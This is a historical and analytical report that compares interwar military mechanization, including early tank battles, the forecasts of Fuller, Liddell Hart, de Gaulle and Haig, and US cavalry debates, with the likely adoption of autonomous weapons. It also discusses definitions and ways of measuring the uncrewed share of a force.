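# Lessons from military mechanization for forecasting the adoption of autonomous weapons

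## Mechanization, autonomy and what a share of an army means

Military mechanization replaced animals and marching with engines. In 1914 armies traveled by train as far as the rails ran, and from there almost everything went on foot or behind horses. Most armies did not put all of their infantry into motor vehicles, some of them armored, until the decades after 1945. Trucks already existed in 1914 and tanks fought from 1916, so most of the delay in mechanizing came after these vehicles were invented.

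A change like mechanization may now be under way. Drones fly most of the strike missions in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and a few weapons can already pick their own targets. Armies took decades to replace horses with engines, and that history may help forecasters estimate how fast autonomous weapons will spread and how much of an army they will come to make up.

People compare mechanization with the adoption of autonomous weapons because armies in the 1920s and 1930s, like armies now, had a promising machine before they agreed on what it was for. The US Army historian Kasey O'Donnell draws this parallel in *Interwar Mechanization to Transformative Robotization* (2025). Mechanization is also complete and well documented, so forecasters can check old predictions against what armies later did. Forecasters disagree, however, on whether the comparison is apt.

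### Riding to the battle and riding through it

Motorization means moving troops, guns and supplies by unarmored motor vehicle instead of on foot or by horse. In the narrow sense, mechanization means equipping troops to fight from armored vehicles, but it can also mean the whole shift from muscle to engines, including trucks. Early on, officers distinguished motorization from mechanization in the narrow sense. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1934), drawing its definitions largely from the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, gave the truck and the tractor as examples of motorization and the tank as an example of mechanization.

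An infantry company of 120 soldiers ordered to take a village 60 kilometers away would need at least two days to get there on foot and would arrive tired. In trucks, it would need a couple of hours. But rifle fire and shell splinters go through a truck, so the soldiers would get out short of the village and attack on foot. Such a company is called motorized because it travels in vehicles but still fights as ordinary infantry.

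If the same 120 soldiers have armored personnel carriers, each with a crew of two and room for eight more, they fill twelve carriers. They can drive up to the first houses under fire, and the guns on the vehicles cover them as they get out. The company is now mechanized, but 24 of its soldiers drive and man the guns, which leaves 96 to clear the houses. It also needs more mechanics, recovery vehicles and fuel trucks to support it than the motorized company does.

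### Uncrewed, remotely controlled and autonomous

Discussions of robot forces conflate three terms. An uncrewed system is a vehicle, aircraft or vessel with no person aboard, whether a remote operator or software steers it. A remotely controlled weapon is an uncrewed weapon that a person steers and fires over a communications link. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

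This report takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on such weapons. The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer itself over the last stretch, but a person still chooses the target. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the U.S. Congress, points out that no definition has international agreement. The American categories depend mainly on the operator's role and much less on how advanced the technology is.

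The same hardware can therefore count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how it is used. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. If so, an army that uses the Altius this way is choosing to operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A change of rules could make every Altius in service an autonomous weapon without any new production.

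An autonomous weapon does not have to be an uncrewed system either, since a ship with hundreds of sailors aboard can carry one. The directive exempts from its special senior review certain supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

Most drones in use are uncrewed but not autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes today's drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats as tied to a human operator by a continuous link. Jamming, hills or distance can cut that link, and most of the machines then crash or drift off course. Software has taken over parts of the operator's job, such as recognizing targets and helping with navigation. When Ukrainian quadcopters struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, software could keep each drone on its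 way after the radio signal failed, but operators had chosen the targets on their screens, according to Just Security.

Official names can obscure these distinctions. In September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), its job is to combine and improve the military's drone operations. A drone operation may not involve any autonomous weapons.

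Drones and autonomous weapons need separate forecasts. An army could triple its drones in two years by buying more and training more pilots, and still have no autonomous weapons. The number of autonomous weapons depends on how well software distinguishes a tank from a tractor, how far commanders trust it, and what lawyers and ministers allow. It may also depend on what people agree to call a weapon. CSIS argues that the definition should include the software that gathers sensor reports and assigns targets to many drones at once, because the decision to strike is moving to that software. Under that definition, an army might acquire an autonomous weapon by installing a program, without changing any of its drones.

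### Five measures and one brigade

The prediction that "a third of the army will be robots" could mean at least five things, because the machines' share of a force depends on whether one counts pieces of equipment, units, tasks done, damage inflicted, or people replaced.

A hypothetical brigade illustrates the differences. It has 4,000 soldiers in forty companies of a hundred. It owns 600 crewed vehicles and guns, 2,300 drones and 100 ground robots (uncrewed land vehicles). Four of the companies only operate and repair the drones and robots.

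In one month the brigade carries out 5,000 tasks. Drones make 800 of the 1,000 strikes and fly 700 of the 1,000 reconnaissance missions. Ground robots and cargo drones make 300 of the 2,000 supply and evacuation runs. Soldiers alone do the remaining 1,000 tasks, which are shifts holding trenches, guarding crossroads and searching buildings. The brigade also destroys 200 enemy vehicles and guns that month, 120 of them with drones. Without uncrewed machines, it would need 4,200 soldiers to do the same work.

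| Measure | Count in the invented brigade | Uncrewed share |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of equipment | 2,400 of 3,000 machines | 80% |
| Damage inflicted | 120 of 200 targets destroyed | 60% |
| Tasks done | 1,800 of 5,000 tasks | 36% |
| Units | 4 of 40 companies | 10% |
| People replaced | 200 of 4,200 soldiers | about 5% |

Most of this brigade's equipment is robotic, but the robots replace only two companies of people, so by that measure it is still an ordinary brigade. A forecast that a third of the brigade would be robotic would be right on three of the measures and wrong on the other two.

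Each measure can also mislead in its own way. A count of equipment gives a hand-launched quadcopter the same weight as a tank, and the drone share rises further if the count covers machines used over a year instead of machines in stock. Suppose the brigade uses up and replaces 1,000 drones a month and, for simplicity, loses none of its crewed vehicles. Over twelve months, 14,400 of the 15,000 machines it uses are uncrewed, or 96 percent, although the way it fights has not changed. Real figures call for the same caution. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month, according to CSIS. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 long-range attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles against Ukrainian cities. That is nearly 24 drones per missile, but the ratio does not show whether the drones or the missiles did more harm.

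Counting tasks comes closer to what people usually mean by an army's work, but the result depends on which tasks are included. The brigade would be 80 percent uncrewed if only strikes counted, and 36 percent if supply runs and guard duty did too. CSIS estimates that drones conduct roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, but that figure doesn't cover the armies' other tasks. A count of tasks also gives a twenty-minute flight the same weight as a night in a trench.

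Measuring the share by damage requires deciding which weapon gets credit for each loss. Suppose that artillery destroyed 40 of the brigade's other 80 targets only after a drone had found them. If finding the target counts, drones had a part in 160 of the 200 losses, and their share rises from 60 percent to 80 percent. Counting units has a different weakness, because the result depends on how the army classifies its units. The count leaves out drones carried by ordinary rifle companies, and a general can raise it just by renaming a company.

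The number of people replaced is the hardest of the five to estimate, because it requires guessing how many people the army would need without the machines. It also has to be a net figure. In the invented brigade, the machines took over the work of 600 soldiers, mostly scouts, drivers and gunners, but created 400 new jobs in the four drone and robot companies, for a net saving of 200. The number of new jobs can be large in real drone units too. CSIS estimates that it takes three to six people to hit a target with a single first-person-view drone (one that a pilot flies through its onboard camera), including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack.

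Advocates of mechanization made their boldest claims about this same measure. The U.S. Naval Institute article argued in 1934 that mechanization and motorization would make troops ten times as mobile, so an army could shed nine-tenths of its mass and fight as well as before. It acknowledged that infantry would still have to occupy captured ground and that the new forces would need mechanics, radio operators and drivers, but it did not reduce the nine-tenths figure to account for them.

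The brigade's figures so far concern uncrewed systems. If 30 of its 3,000 machines can select and attack targets without an operator, and the software did so in 10 of the month's 1,000 strikes, then 80 percent of the brigade's equipment is uncrewed but 1 percent is autonomous. Its drones make 80 percent of the strikes, while autonomous weapons make 1 percent.

### When a forecast comes true

Even with an agreed measure, a forecaster can be right about a machine at one date and wrong about it for decades afterward, because adoption happens in three stages. First the machine works, then an army fields it, and finally it does most of the work.

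A machine counts as working once someone has shown it doing the job in a trial or in combat. Fielding is a higher standard, which the U.S. Department of Defense defines as placing a weapon in operational use or making it available for such use. The definition expressly excludes testing, exercises and experiments, so a hundred robots at a demonstration would not count as fielded. Doing most of the work is a higher standard still, and the phrase has no meaning until the forecaster specifies the work and which of the five measures applies.

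The gaps between the stages can be long. American troops fought with borrowed French Renault FT light tanks in 1918, so by then the tank worked and was in service. O'Donnell counts twenty years of development from the limited Renault to the M4 Sherman, the American army's main tank of the Second World War, with 51 light and 38 medium variants between 1923 and 1943. It was correct to say in 1918 that the tank had arrived, but that would have misled an officer planning the army of 1930.

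Autonomous weapons reached the first stage more than thirty years ago, at least for one narrow kind of target. The Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack enemy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, and according to Just Security, it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Sources disagree on whether any army has fielded a more general autonomous weapon, partly because they use different standards. Russia deployed a drone called the V2U in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack targets without an operator. CSIS calls it the closest anyone has come to full onboard autonomy and says nobody has fielded a fully autonomous weapon, but later in the same paper it says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. CSIS's standard requires a machine to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate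 without satellite signals, identify the target and decide how to strike it. The Pentagon's directive requires only that the weapon select and engage targets without further intervention, and the V2U meets that standard if the Ukrainian reports are accurate. A forecast that some army would field an autonomous weapon by 2026 would then be correct under the directive but premature under CSIS's standard.

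Drones and autonomous weapons differ most at the third stage. CSIS estimates that uncrewed systems already carry out most strikes in Ukraine, but people still steer nearly all of these systems.

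## 1914–1934: the first tanks and the predictions of all-machine armies

When Britain went to war in August 1914, its army owned about 25,000 horses and roughly a hundred motor vehicles. It acquired over 100,000 more horses within two weeks, and by mid-1917 it had about 800,000 horses and mules across all its fronts. The motor fleet grew faster, to some 56,000 trucks and 23,000 cars by the armistice of November 1918, but the army still had more than ten horses or mules for every truck.

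Cavalrymen rode only a minority of these animals. Most of the others pulled guns, ambulances and supply wagons from the railheads to the front, often through mud that stopped trucks. To feed the animals, Britain shipped a slightly greater weight of hay and oats to France than of ammunition. The Royal Flying Corps, the newest service, also depended on horses. A 1917 document posted in a Great War Forum discussion (phil andrade and others, 2011) shows one squadron using them to move its ground staff.

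### Tanks in battle, 1916–1918

The British built the tank to help infantry advance on foot, not to replace the horse. It was supposed to crush barbed wire, cross trenches and silence machine guns.

The British army allotted 49 tanks to their first battle, on the Somme on September 15, 1916. Seventeen broke down or got stuck on the way to their starting points. Of the 32 that set off, nine broke down and five got stuck. Another nine never caught up with the infantry, though they helped clear positions where Germans were still holding out. Only nine went ahead of the infantry as planned.

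Less than two weeks later, one tank drove along a German trench near the village of Gueudecourt, firing its machine guns, while two companies of infantry followed. In under an hour they took nearly 1,500 yards of trench and 370 prisoners, with five British casualties. In November the army sent eight tanks into the mud along the river Ancre, and all eight got stuck or were hit, so that autumn's fighting could have supported either enthusiasm or skepticism about tanks.

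At Cambrai, on November 20, 1917, the Tank Corps finally fought on firm ground that shellfire had barely touched. It brought 476 tanks, 378 of them for fighting and the rest for supply, signals and clearing wire. The artillery fired no preliminary bombardment, so the attack surprised the Germans. The tanks crossed the widest trenches by dropping bundles of brushwood into them. In twelve hours the British advanced about as far as they had in three months at Ypres that year. But by nightfall 179 tanks were out of action. German fire had disabled 65 of them, while 71 had broken down and 43 had got stuck.

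The tanks depended on other troops. At the village of Flesquières they got too far ahead of their infantry, and German field guns knocked them out at short range. Machine gunners hidden in the ruins then held up the infantry until dark. Ten days later a German counterattack took back much of the ground won in the battle.

The attack at Amiens on August 8, 1918, was the largest tank attack since Cambrai. 1914-1918-online's *Amiens, Battle of* lists 342 heavy tanks, 72 lighter and faster Whippets, and 120 supply tanks. The center of the British attack advanced almost twelve kilometers by mid-afternoon, but the number of tanks in action then fell each day.

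| Date in August 1918 | British fighting tanks in action or available |
|---|---|
| 8 | 414 to 430 |
| 9 | 145 |
| 10 | 67 to 85 |
| 11 | 38 |
| 12 | 6 |

*Tanks in the 'Hundred Days' 1918* (Blaber, 2015) takes the highest figure for the first day and the figure for August 11 from a report by the Tank Corps commander, Hugh Elles. The Tank Museum's *The Battle of Amiens* puts the number of tanks available on August 10 at 85 and attributes the decline to breakdowns, exhausted crews and combat losses. The count of six working tanks on August 12 comes from 1914-1918-online. The ranges arise partly because some sources count tanks that fought and others count tanks that could have fought.

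German guns did much of the damage, hitting 39 of the 145 tanks that fought on August 9 and 30 of the 67 that fought the next day. But the tanks would soon have worn out anyway. British staff officers concluded after the battle that a heavy tank could fight for about three days before it needed an overhaul. According to Blaber, Elles expected a Mark V, the newest heavy tank, to last 200 miles, because the wheels that drove its tracks wore out. He expected a Whippet to last 400 miles.

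Most of the tanks missing from the later days of the battle were lost only temporarily. The corps handed 480 to its salvage teams, and by mid-October its workshops had repaired and returned more than 250 of the tanks knocked out since August 8. A report for the week ending August 19 listed 738 tanks in France as fit to fight, although 250 of them were obsolete. On September 29 the corps used at least 173 in a single attack. Blaber suspects that it could have fielded more that autumn but was saving crews and machines for 1919. On November 9 the training schools held 205 tanks, nearly as many as the 240 with the fighting brigades.

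New production did little to help. In July 1918, factories delivered only a third as many tanks as the government had forecast in March, and output also fell 50 percent short of a revised forecast. The officials had access to the factories' own figures and were forecasting only four months ahead, whereas anyone predicting the army of 1930 had far less information.

At the armistice, the evidence showed only that tanks could break a trench line on dry ground if infantry and artillery came with them, and that they needed days or weeks of repair afterward. Anyone predicting whether a faster and sturdier tank would change armies altogether had to extrapolate.

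### From Wells's ironclads to Fuller's one-man army

H. G. Wells imagined armored fighting machines before any tank existed, in his short story "The Land Ironclads", published in the *Strand Magazine* in December 1903. Two armies face each other in trenches, and neither can advance. One side sends forward about fourteen armored machines, each 25 to 30 meters long, which crawl over the trenches on wheels fitted with feet. Riflemen inside shoot the defenders using mechanical sights, and by the end of the morning the defending army has collapsed.

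Wells's argument was about people as much as machines. The losers are hardy countrymen, good riders and good shots, who despise their opponents as townsmen. The townsmen win because they understand engineering, which has made stamina and horsemanship unimportant. Wells gave no date for the arrival of such machines. Tanks first fought thirteen years after the story appeared, but they were about a third as long as his machines and much less reliable.

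The boldest forecasts came from J. F. C. Fuller, the Tank Corps's chief staff officer. In May 1918 he completed a scheme for the following year's campaign, later known as Plan 1919. Heavy tanks and infantry would pin the German front while a new fast tank, the Medium D, drove past the trenches to the headquarters behind them and aircraft bombed supply and road centers. Fuller wanted the attackers to leave German telephone and telegraph lines alone so that news of the disaster would spread. The encyclopedia article *Plan 1919* quotes his reasoning: "Bad news confuses, confusion stimulates panic." An army without working headquarters could not move its reserves or supplies, so Fuller expected it to collapse before its troops were destroyed.

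The plan called for nearly 5,000 tanks. British factories produced 1,282 in 1918, according to official figures cited by Blaber, although France was also building thousands of light tanks. The Medium D also had to reach 20 miles an hour, almost three times the speed of the fastest British tank of the time, according to History of War's *Medium D tank*. The war ended before anyone could try the plan, and the army later cancelled the Medium D in favor of another design. Other senior British officers had similar ideas by 1918, so Fuller was less isolated than his later reputation suggests.

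After the war Fuller went much further, arguing in a 1919 prize essay that tanks could take over the work of both infantry and cavalry. He expanded the case in 1920. He noted that as guns improved, soldiers had to spread out to survive. Men with early firearms stood twenty-five ranks deep so that some were always ready to fire, Wellington's infantry stood in two ranks, and by 1899 riflemen attacked ten to fifteen paces apart. In 1914 they went into trenches, where they were safer but could not advance. Armor would let them leave the trenches, but a man cannot carry enough of it, so Fuller concluded that the infantryman would have to get into a tank.

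To support this, he estimated that six men in a tank could fire 300 rounds a minute, as many as thirty riflemen in open order, and that the riflemen's bullets would not hurt them. He thought armies would follow factories, which had replaced muscle with engines and produced more with fewer workers.

He therefore forecast that tanks would move over land as ships move over the sea, and that fleets of them would fight each other between fortified bases. Perhaps 0.5 or 1 percent of a country's population would fight, while many more people worked in arms factories. A mechanical police force of 20,000 to 25,000 could replace the 75,000 British and 150,000 Indian troops then holding India, a cut of about nine-tenths. The furthest stage he foresaw was an army of one man, who might sit thousands of miles from the battlefield and set off machines by pressing a button.

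Few of these claims had deadlines. Fuller thought ships might carry tanks to an enemy coast within four or five years. He also described an imaginary battle, set in 1923, in which tanks moving at fifteen miles an hour, hidden by smoke or darkness, capture the headquarters of a German army that still relies on large numbers of men.

Fuller considered how an enemy might stop a tank. He admitted that a field gun could destroy one in the open, but only if the gunners could see it, and he expected smoke to blind them. Infantry might use a heavy machine gun, but two men can carry only about 80 pounds, and he saw no reason why a tank could not have armor thick enough to resist a gun of that weight. He argued that any heavier gun would need a mounting, probably a motorized one, and would then become a tank or a tank destroyer.

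The last step of the argument was weak, because a gun can be too heavy to carry and still light enough to tow into place and hide. By the mid-1930s armies were buying 37-millimeter antitank guns that weighed less than half a ton, and a few men could push one behind a hedge. These guns cost far less than the tanks they could destroy, and they let infantry stay on the battlefield without getting into tanks.

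Fuller also played down the problem of fuel, which he knew well. Before Cambrai the Tank Corps had stockpiled 165,000 gallons of gasoline, about 350 for each tank, and 55,000 pounds of grease. Trains carried the tanks to the battle area, and light railways delivered most of the stores. Yet Fuller predicted that in future wars a tank column could march on Kabul and abandon its supply line, because aircraft would bring whatever it needed.

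### Smaller armies of professionals

Liddell Hart, a former infantry officer, took up Fuller's ideas in the 1920s but favored a more gradual timetable. In a 1924 essay, he proposed that the army first put the transport and guns of its existing divisions on wheels and tracks, and only later rebuild the divisions around tanks.

Liddell Hart gave his reasoning in *Paris, or the Future of War* (1925). He argued that the purpose of war is to break the enemy's will, and that killing the enemy's soldiers is a slow and wasteful way to do it. In his view, commanders in the First World War had gone wrong by treating the opposing army as the target. Aircraft could pass over that army and strike at cities and industry, with gas if necessary. On land, tanks would do what heavy cavalry had once done, going around the army or through a weak point in it to reach the enemy's command and communications. Infantry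 would survive as a kind of marines, riding with the tank fleet and getting out to clear woods, hills and captured positions.

In *The Remaking of Modern Armies* (1927), Liddell Hart argued against conscription. He thought mass armies were slow, hard to feed and easy to paralyze, and that short-service soldiers could not master complicated machines. He therefore expected armies to rely on quality rather than numbers, and a small mechanized army to beat a large one on foot.

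The British army of the time looked very different. Hansard (1925), the record of debates in Parliament, lists four infantry divisions, three cavalry brigades and two tank battalions among the troops due to take part in that year's maneuvers, the first since the war. One aim was to try out tanks and armored cars alongside cavalry and infantry, so the army was testing them as additions to its existing forces.

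In *Vers l'armée de métier* (*Toward a Professional Army*, 1934), Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel in the French army, proposed a more limited change than Fuller or Liddell Hart had. He wanted a corps of 100,000 professional soldiers in six armored divisions and one light division for reconnaissance. Each armored division would have about 500 tanks, with infantry and artillery in tracked vehicles that could keep up. The conscript army would remain and hold the front behind this corps.

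De Gaulle based his case for a professional corps on France's position. The northern frontier had no natural barrier, Paris lay close to it, and Germany had more people and more industry. Conscripts would need weeks to mobilize, and a year or so of service was too short for them to learn to run a tank force. France had also promised to defend allies in eastern Europe. A professional corps could attack at once to help them, while an army that could only sit behind fortifications could not.

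In 1935 the politician Paul Reynaud put Charles de Gaulle's proposal for an armored corps before parliament, in a bill that would have required the corps to be ready by April 15, 1940. Parliament rejected the bill. Germany invaded France on May 10, 1940, with armored divisions in the lead.

### Haig and the well-bred horse

Douglas Haig, who had commanded the British armies in France, made the best-known prediction on the other side. Writers often quote him as saying that aircraft and tanks are only accessories to the man and the horse, and that the future will find as much use as ever for the well-bred horse. The usual version is close to his words but omits the occasion and part of his argument.

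phil andrade and the other forum members traced the remark to *The Times* of June 5, 1925, which reported a speech that Haig had given the day before. He was then a retired officer accepting an honorary diploma from the Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons, an audience with good reason to hope that the army would keep its horses. Liddell Hart quoted the speech in 1959 in his history of British tanks. He changed the newspaper's summary into the first person, cut several sentences and did not mention the veterinarians. In his book the words read as a protest against modernizing the army.

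In the missing sentences, Haig explained why he thought modern firepower gave the horse more opportunities. He said that new inventions had always produced their own antidotes. Machine guns firing at 5,000 to 6,000 yards could create a decisive moment in a battle, he argued, and mounted troops and mounted artillery could cover the distance in time to use it, while infantry loaded with equipment could not.

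Haig had said much the same to a different audience, so he held this belief himself and was not just being polite to the veterinarians. Reuter's *Lessons of the War* (1921) reports him attacking a plan to disband four cavalry regiments. Haig argued that the German commander Erich Ludendorff might have brought disaster on the Allies in March 1918 if he had had enough cavalry southeast of Amiens. He also said the war had shown that tanks, aircraft and heavy guns could not replace cavalry.

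Haig also saw value in machines. In his final dispatch from France, in 1919, he credited motor transport, tanks, aircraft and other "mechanical contrivances" with giving greater driving power to war. The side that had more of them enjoyed a very favorable position, according to the text reproduced in the forum thread *Haig on the value of mechanical contrivances*. He added that such weapons could not decide a campaign on their own and that their real function was to help infantry close with the enemy, a view that proved more accurate than his view of the horse.

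The *Manchester Guardian* answered the 1925 speech with its own forecast, which the *Auckland Star* summarized that August in *The Declining Horse*. The *Guardian* expected machines to supersede the horse where armies were huge and had immense mechanical resources, but thought the horse might still be invaluable in more open campaigns with less machinery. It pointed out that cavalry had achieved little on the Western Front for most of the First World War but had routed the Ottoman army in Palestine.

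### Scoring the predictions

The armies of the Second World War are a fair test of the other forecasts. Armored divisions led many of the war's decisive offensives, but most soldiers in most armies served outside them, and several large armies still moved their guns and supplies largely by horse.

| Prediction | Direction | Speed | Final share of machines | Left out or played down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
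| Wells, 1903 | Right | No date | Too high | Breakdowns, fuel, better guns in the next battle |
| Fuller, Plan 1919 | Right | About twenty years too early | None given | Factory output, reliability |
| Fuller, 1919–1920 | Right | Too early | Far too high | Antitank guns, infantry, fuel, mass armies |
| Liddell Hart, 1924–1927 | Right | No firm date | Too high | Antitank guns, the survival of mass armies |
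| De Gaulle, 1934 | Right | About right | About right | Air support, antitank guns |
| Haig, 1925 | Wrong | Right for about twenty years | Too low | Better engines and tracks |

Some of these scores are generous. De Gaulle was making a proposal, not strictly a forecast, and he had sixteen more years of evidence than Fuller had in 1918. Wells was writing fiction. People also remember these men because tanks turned out to matter. Someone who wrongly predicted in 1920, with equal confidence, that a different machine would transform war would not appear in the table. Five correct directions out of six are therefore weak evidence of how often military visionaries pick the right machine.

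Fuller's reputation rests mostly on the predictions in that first column. *J.F.C. Fuller*, an American military study of his foresight, opens with the historian S. L. A. Marshall praising him for anticipating the changing form of war and speeding up the revolution in weapons. He deserves the praise for Plan 1919, whose main idea resembles that of the German campaign of 1940. But the numbers he gave in 1920 were badly wrong. Britain's army alone took in about 6 percent of the population by 1945, at least six times the share he had expected for the fighting forces. The Indian army, which he had wanted to replace with a small police force, grew to more than two million.

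The most common error was overstating the final share. Wells, Fuller and Liddell Hart all made it, as did the American article of 1934 that predicted armies would shed nine-tenths of their mass. Dates are harder to assess because the forecasters gave so few. The dates Fuller gave were too early.

These men had seen or imagined the tank attacking a defended line, the task it did best, and they generalized from that to everything else an army does. But somebody still had to hold the ground, guard the roads and bring up the fuel. Even in the attack at Amiens, The Tank Museum points out, the infantry remained the main force and the tanks supported them. By Blaber's figures, the Tank Corps had 13,336 people at its peak in July 1918, less than 1 percent of the British force in France. Its part in that autumn's victories was much larger than its share of the army's headcount, so a forecaster who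 looked only at the battles could easily overestimate that share.

They also assumed that the enemy would not adapt. In his forecast, Fuller raised the tank's speed from five miles an hour to fifteen but pitted it against a German army that had learned nothing since 1918. Haig was wrong about the horse, but he was right that inventions lead to countermeasures. One of these was the antitank gun, which helped infantry remain useful in a war with many tanks.

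The usefulness of a forecast also depended on the time horizon. Haig's was a safer guide than Fuller's for an officer equipping an army for 1930, when armies still had large numbers of horses and few reliable tanks, but it would have been useless for planning the army of 1960. The *Manchester Guardian* avoided both mistakes by predicting that the horse's fate would depend on how many machines the combatants could afford, which differed greatly from one army to the next.

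## 1919–1940: why armies were slow to give up the horse

The *Manchester Guardian* expected the horse to last longest where machines were scarce. Historians of the interwar years more often blamed cavalry officers, who loved their horses and supposedly obstructed the tank. A third view is that the tanks and trucks of the time were not good enough to replace the horse.

These explanations overlap, but they imply different patterns of mechanization. If cavalry officers were the obstacle, even an army with money and good tanks would have stalled. If the obstacle was a lack of money, the richest armies would have mechanized first and the others as soon as their budgets grew. If the machines weren't good enough, the large armies would have mechanized at roughly the same time, since they all had access to similar engines, tracks and armor.

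The United States had about three-quarters of the world's motor vehicles in 1930 but did not form an armored division until July 1940.

### Polo and practical objections

Tedesco (1995), in *"Greasy Automatons" and "The Horsey Set"*, studied American cavalry officers' letters, staff papers and professional journal and found the branch divided over mechanization. The military historian Edward Katzenbach had argued in 1958 that conservative officers stifled American mechanization and that nobody inside the cavalry pressed for change, and later writers on military reform often repeated this. Tedesco found that a few reformers wanted to build up mechanized cavalry as fast as they could. Conservatives would accept some armored vehicles as long as no horse regiment had to give up men for them. Most officers were in between and favored gradual change. The true reactionaries who wrote in the *Cavalry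 Journal* were nearly all foreigners, such as a baron who claimed in 1939 that a man on horseback was ten times less vulnerable than a man on foot.

Tedesco was a cavalry officer himself, so his sympathy for his predecessors is unsurprising. According to Hayes (2025) in *From Horses to Tanks*, the historian Alexander Bielakowski also found a middle group, but his "pragmatists" either had no opinion or kept it to themselves. They would have been less useful to the reformers than Tedesco's moderates.

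Cavalrymen were attached to their horses. The army's daily reports listed horses by name and number, just as they listed riders. Polo, hunting and horse shows filled the officers' free time, and in 1921 the first Chief of Cavalry, the general who headed the branch, recommended polo as the best training in quick thinking. In the mid-1930s, a lieutenant who wanted to join the mechanized cavalry first had to serve with horses and pass an advanced riding course.

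But the horsemen also had practical arguments. Unlike horses, trucks mostly had to stay on roads. Army planners thought another European war unlikely and prepared to defend the Western Hemisphere, the Philippines and American interests in China, often in country with few roads. George Patton, who had commanded tanks in 1918 and then returned to the cavalry, wrote in 1929 that a fast cross-country vehicle was not yet technically possible. He added that he had seldom seen ground where machines could operate without infantry to fight for them and cavalry to scout for them.

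### Old tanks and small budgets

The army's first trial supported Patton's doubts. In November 1927 the secretary of war, Dwight Davis, watched a British mechanized force defeat infantry and cavalry three times its size in less than two days, and he ordered an American equivalent. In July 1928 the army assembled the Experimental Mechanized Force outside Washington. It had about 3,000 men, with two tank battalions, infantry and artillery in trucks, and a troop of armored cars. Almost all the tanks and trucks dated from the First World War. Even when everything was running, the force barely managed four miles an hour on the march, hardly faster than a man walking. Its commander asked the War Department to cancel a visit by foreign attachés to spare the army embarrassment.

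The force's machines were not the best available in 1928. The army was still using them because it had relied on war surplus for a decade, while Britain already had a much faster tank, the Vickers Medium. The force's failure was therefore better evidence of how little the army had spent on tanks since 1918 than of what a well-equipped mechanized force could do.

Major Adna Chaffee, a cavalryman and former member of the army's riding team, sat on the board that studied the trial. He had known nothing about tanks before he joined the General Staff, and he left the exercises convinced that tying tanks to marching infantry was a mistake. In October 1928 the board proposed a permanent force of 2,000 men with modern equipment, at a cost of $1 million a year from 1931 to 1933. The Depression began before the plan could go to Congress, and the General Staff dropped it.

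The army settled for a force of about 550 men, fifteen tanks and ten armored cars, which assembled at Fort Eustis, Virginia, in late 1930. Its commander, Colonel Daniel Van Voorhis, was a cavalryman who expected to lead a fast unit. His executive officer welcomed him with a demonstration attack, walking in front of the old tanks and directing them with signal flags.

This force lasted only about a year. A law of 1920 had given all tanks to the infantry, so the infantry claimed the unit, and the other branches objected to losing the troops they had lent it. In May 1931 the chief of staff, Douglas MacArthur, broke up the force and told each branch to mechanize for its own purposes. To get around the law, the cavalry called its tanks "combat cars".

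The U.S. Army's budgets stayed very small through the early 1930s. In 1933 it asked for $304 million of public works money to modernize its equipment, and President Roosevelt approved $10 million. When the mechanized cavalry regiment went to its first large maneuvers, at Fort Riley, Kansas, in the spring of 1934, it had four of its twenty-four combat cars and used trucks in place of the other twenty.

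Officers disagreed about whether machines were expensive. An artillery officer told the Army War College in 1931 that vehicles were significantly cheaper than animals to maintain and operate. In 1935, an infantry officer calculated that equipping one troop of scout cars cost as much as buying horses for three regiments, and that one radio cost as much as twenty-five horses. Both may have been right, since the artillery officer was counting running costs and the infantry officer the purchase price. But an army that had to buy vehicles out of the current year's budget would naturally keep the horses it had.

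### A fixed number of soldiers

The army was short of men as well as money. Congress had authorized 280,000 men in 1920 but funded only about 130,000 for much of the period. The cavalry shrank from twenty-five regiments to fourteen, most of them at half strength, while the new Air Corps and the antiaircraft and antitank units took men from the older branches. Every mechanized regiment therefore meant one fewer horse regiment, and officers who had no objection to tanks could still object to losing their own unit.

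Local politics also slowed mechanization, an obstacle that none of the three usual explanations covers. When the War Department chose the 1st Cavalry for mechanization in 1931, the regiment had to move from near Marfa, Texas, to Fort Knox, Kentucky. Local politicians did not want to lose a garrison during the Depression, and their congressmen delayed the move for more than a year. A few years later, South Dakota's politicians kept the 4th Cavalry from moving at all, and the War Department mechanized a different regiment in 1936.

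The 1934 maneuvers did little to settle whether mechanized cavalry was better than horse cavalry. The mechanized regiment won most of its engagements through speed, even though its combat cars were imaginary. The horse regiments beat it in night attacks and denied it bridges and river crossings. Chaffee concluded that mechanized cavalry was superior, while the official report concluded that the army needed both kinds.

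The horse regiments had received .50-caliber machine guns, which packhorses could carry and which could pierce most contemporary tanks at 500 yards. The report also confidently predicted that nobody could build armor thick enough to stop the bullet without making the tank too heavy to be useful. Armies managed to do so after the Spanish Civil War began in 1936. Until then, many cavalrymen had a respectable technical reason to believe that a modernized horse regiment could fight tanks.

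Guy Henry and Leon Kromer, who led the cavalry from 1930 to 1938, both supported mechanization, but they tried to keep horse and machine together in one branch and avoided forcing a choice between them. Tedesco blames them for this. He concludes that most cavalrymen were open to change but that their chiefs put the unity of the branch ahead of its fighting power.

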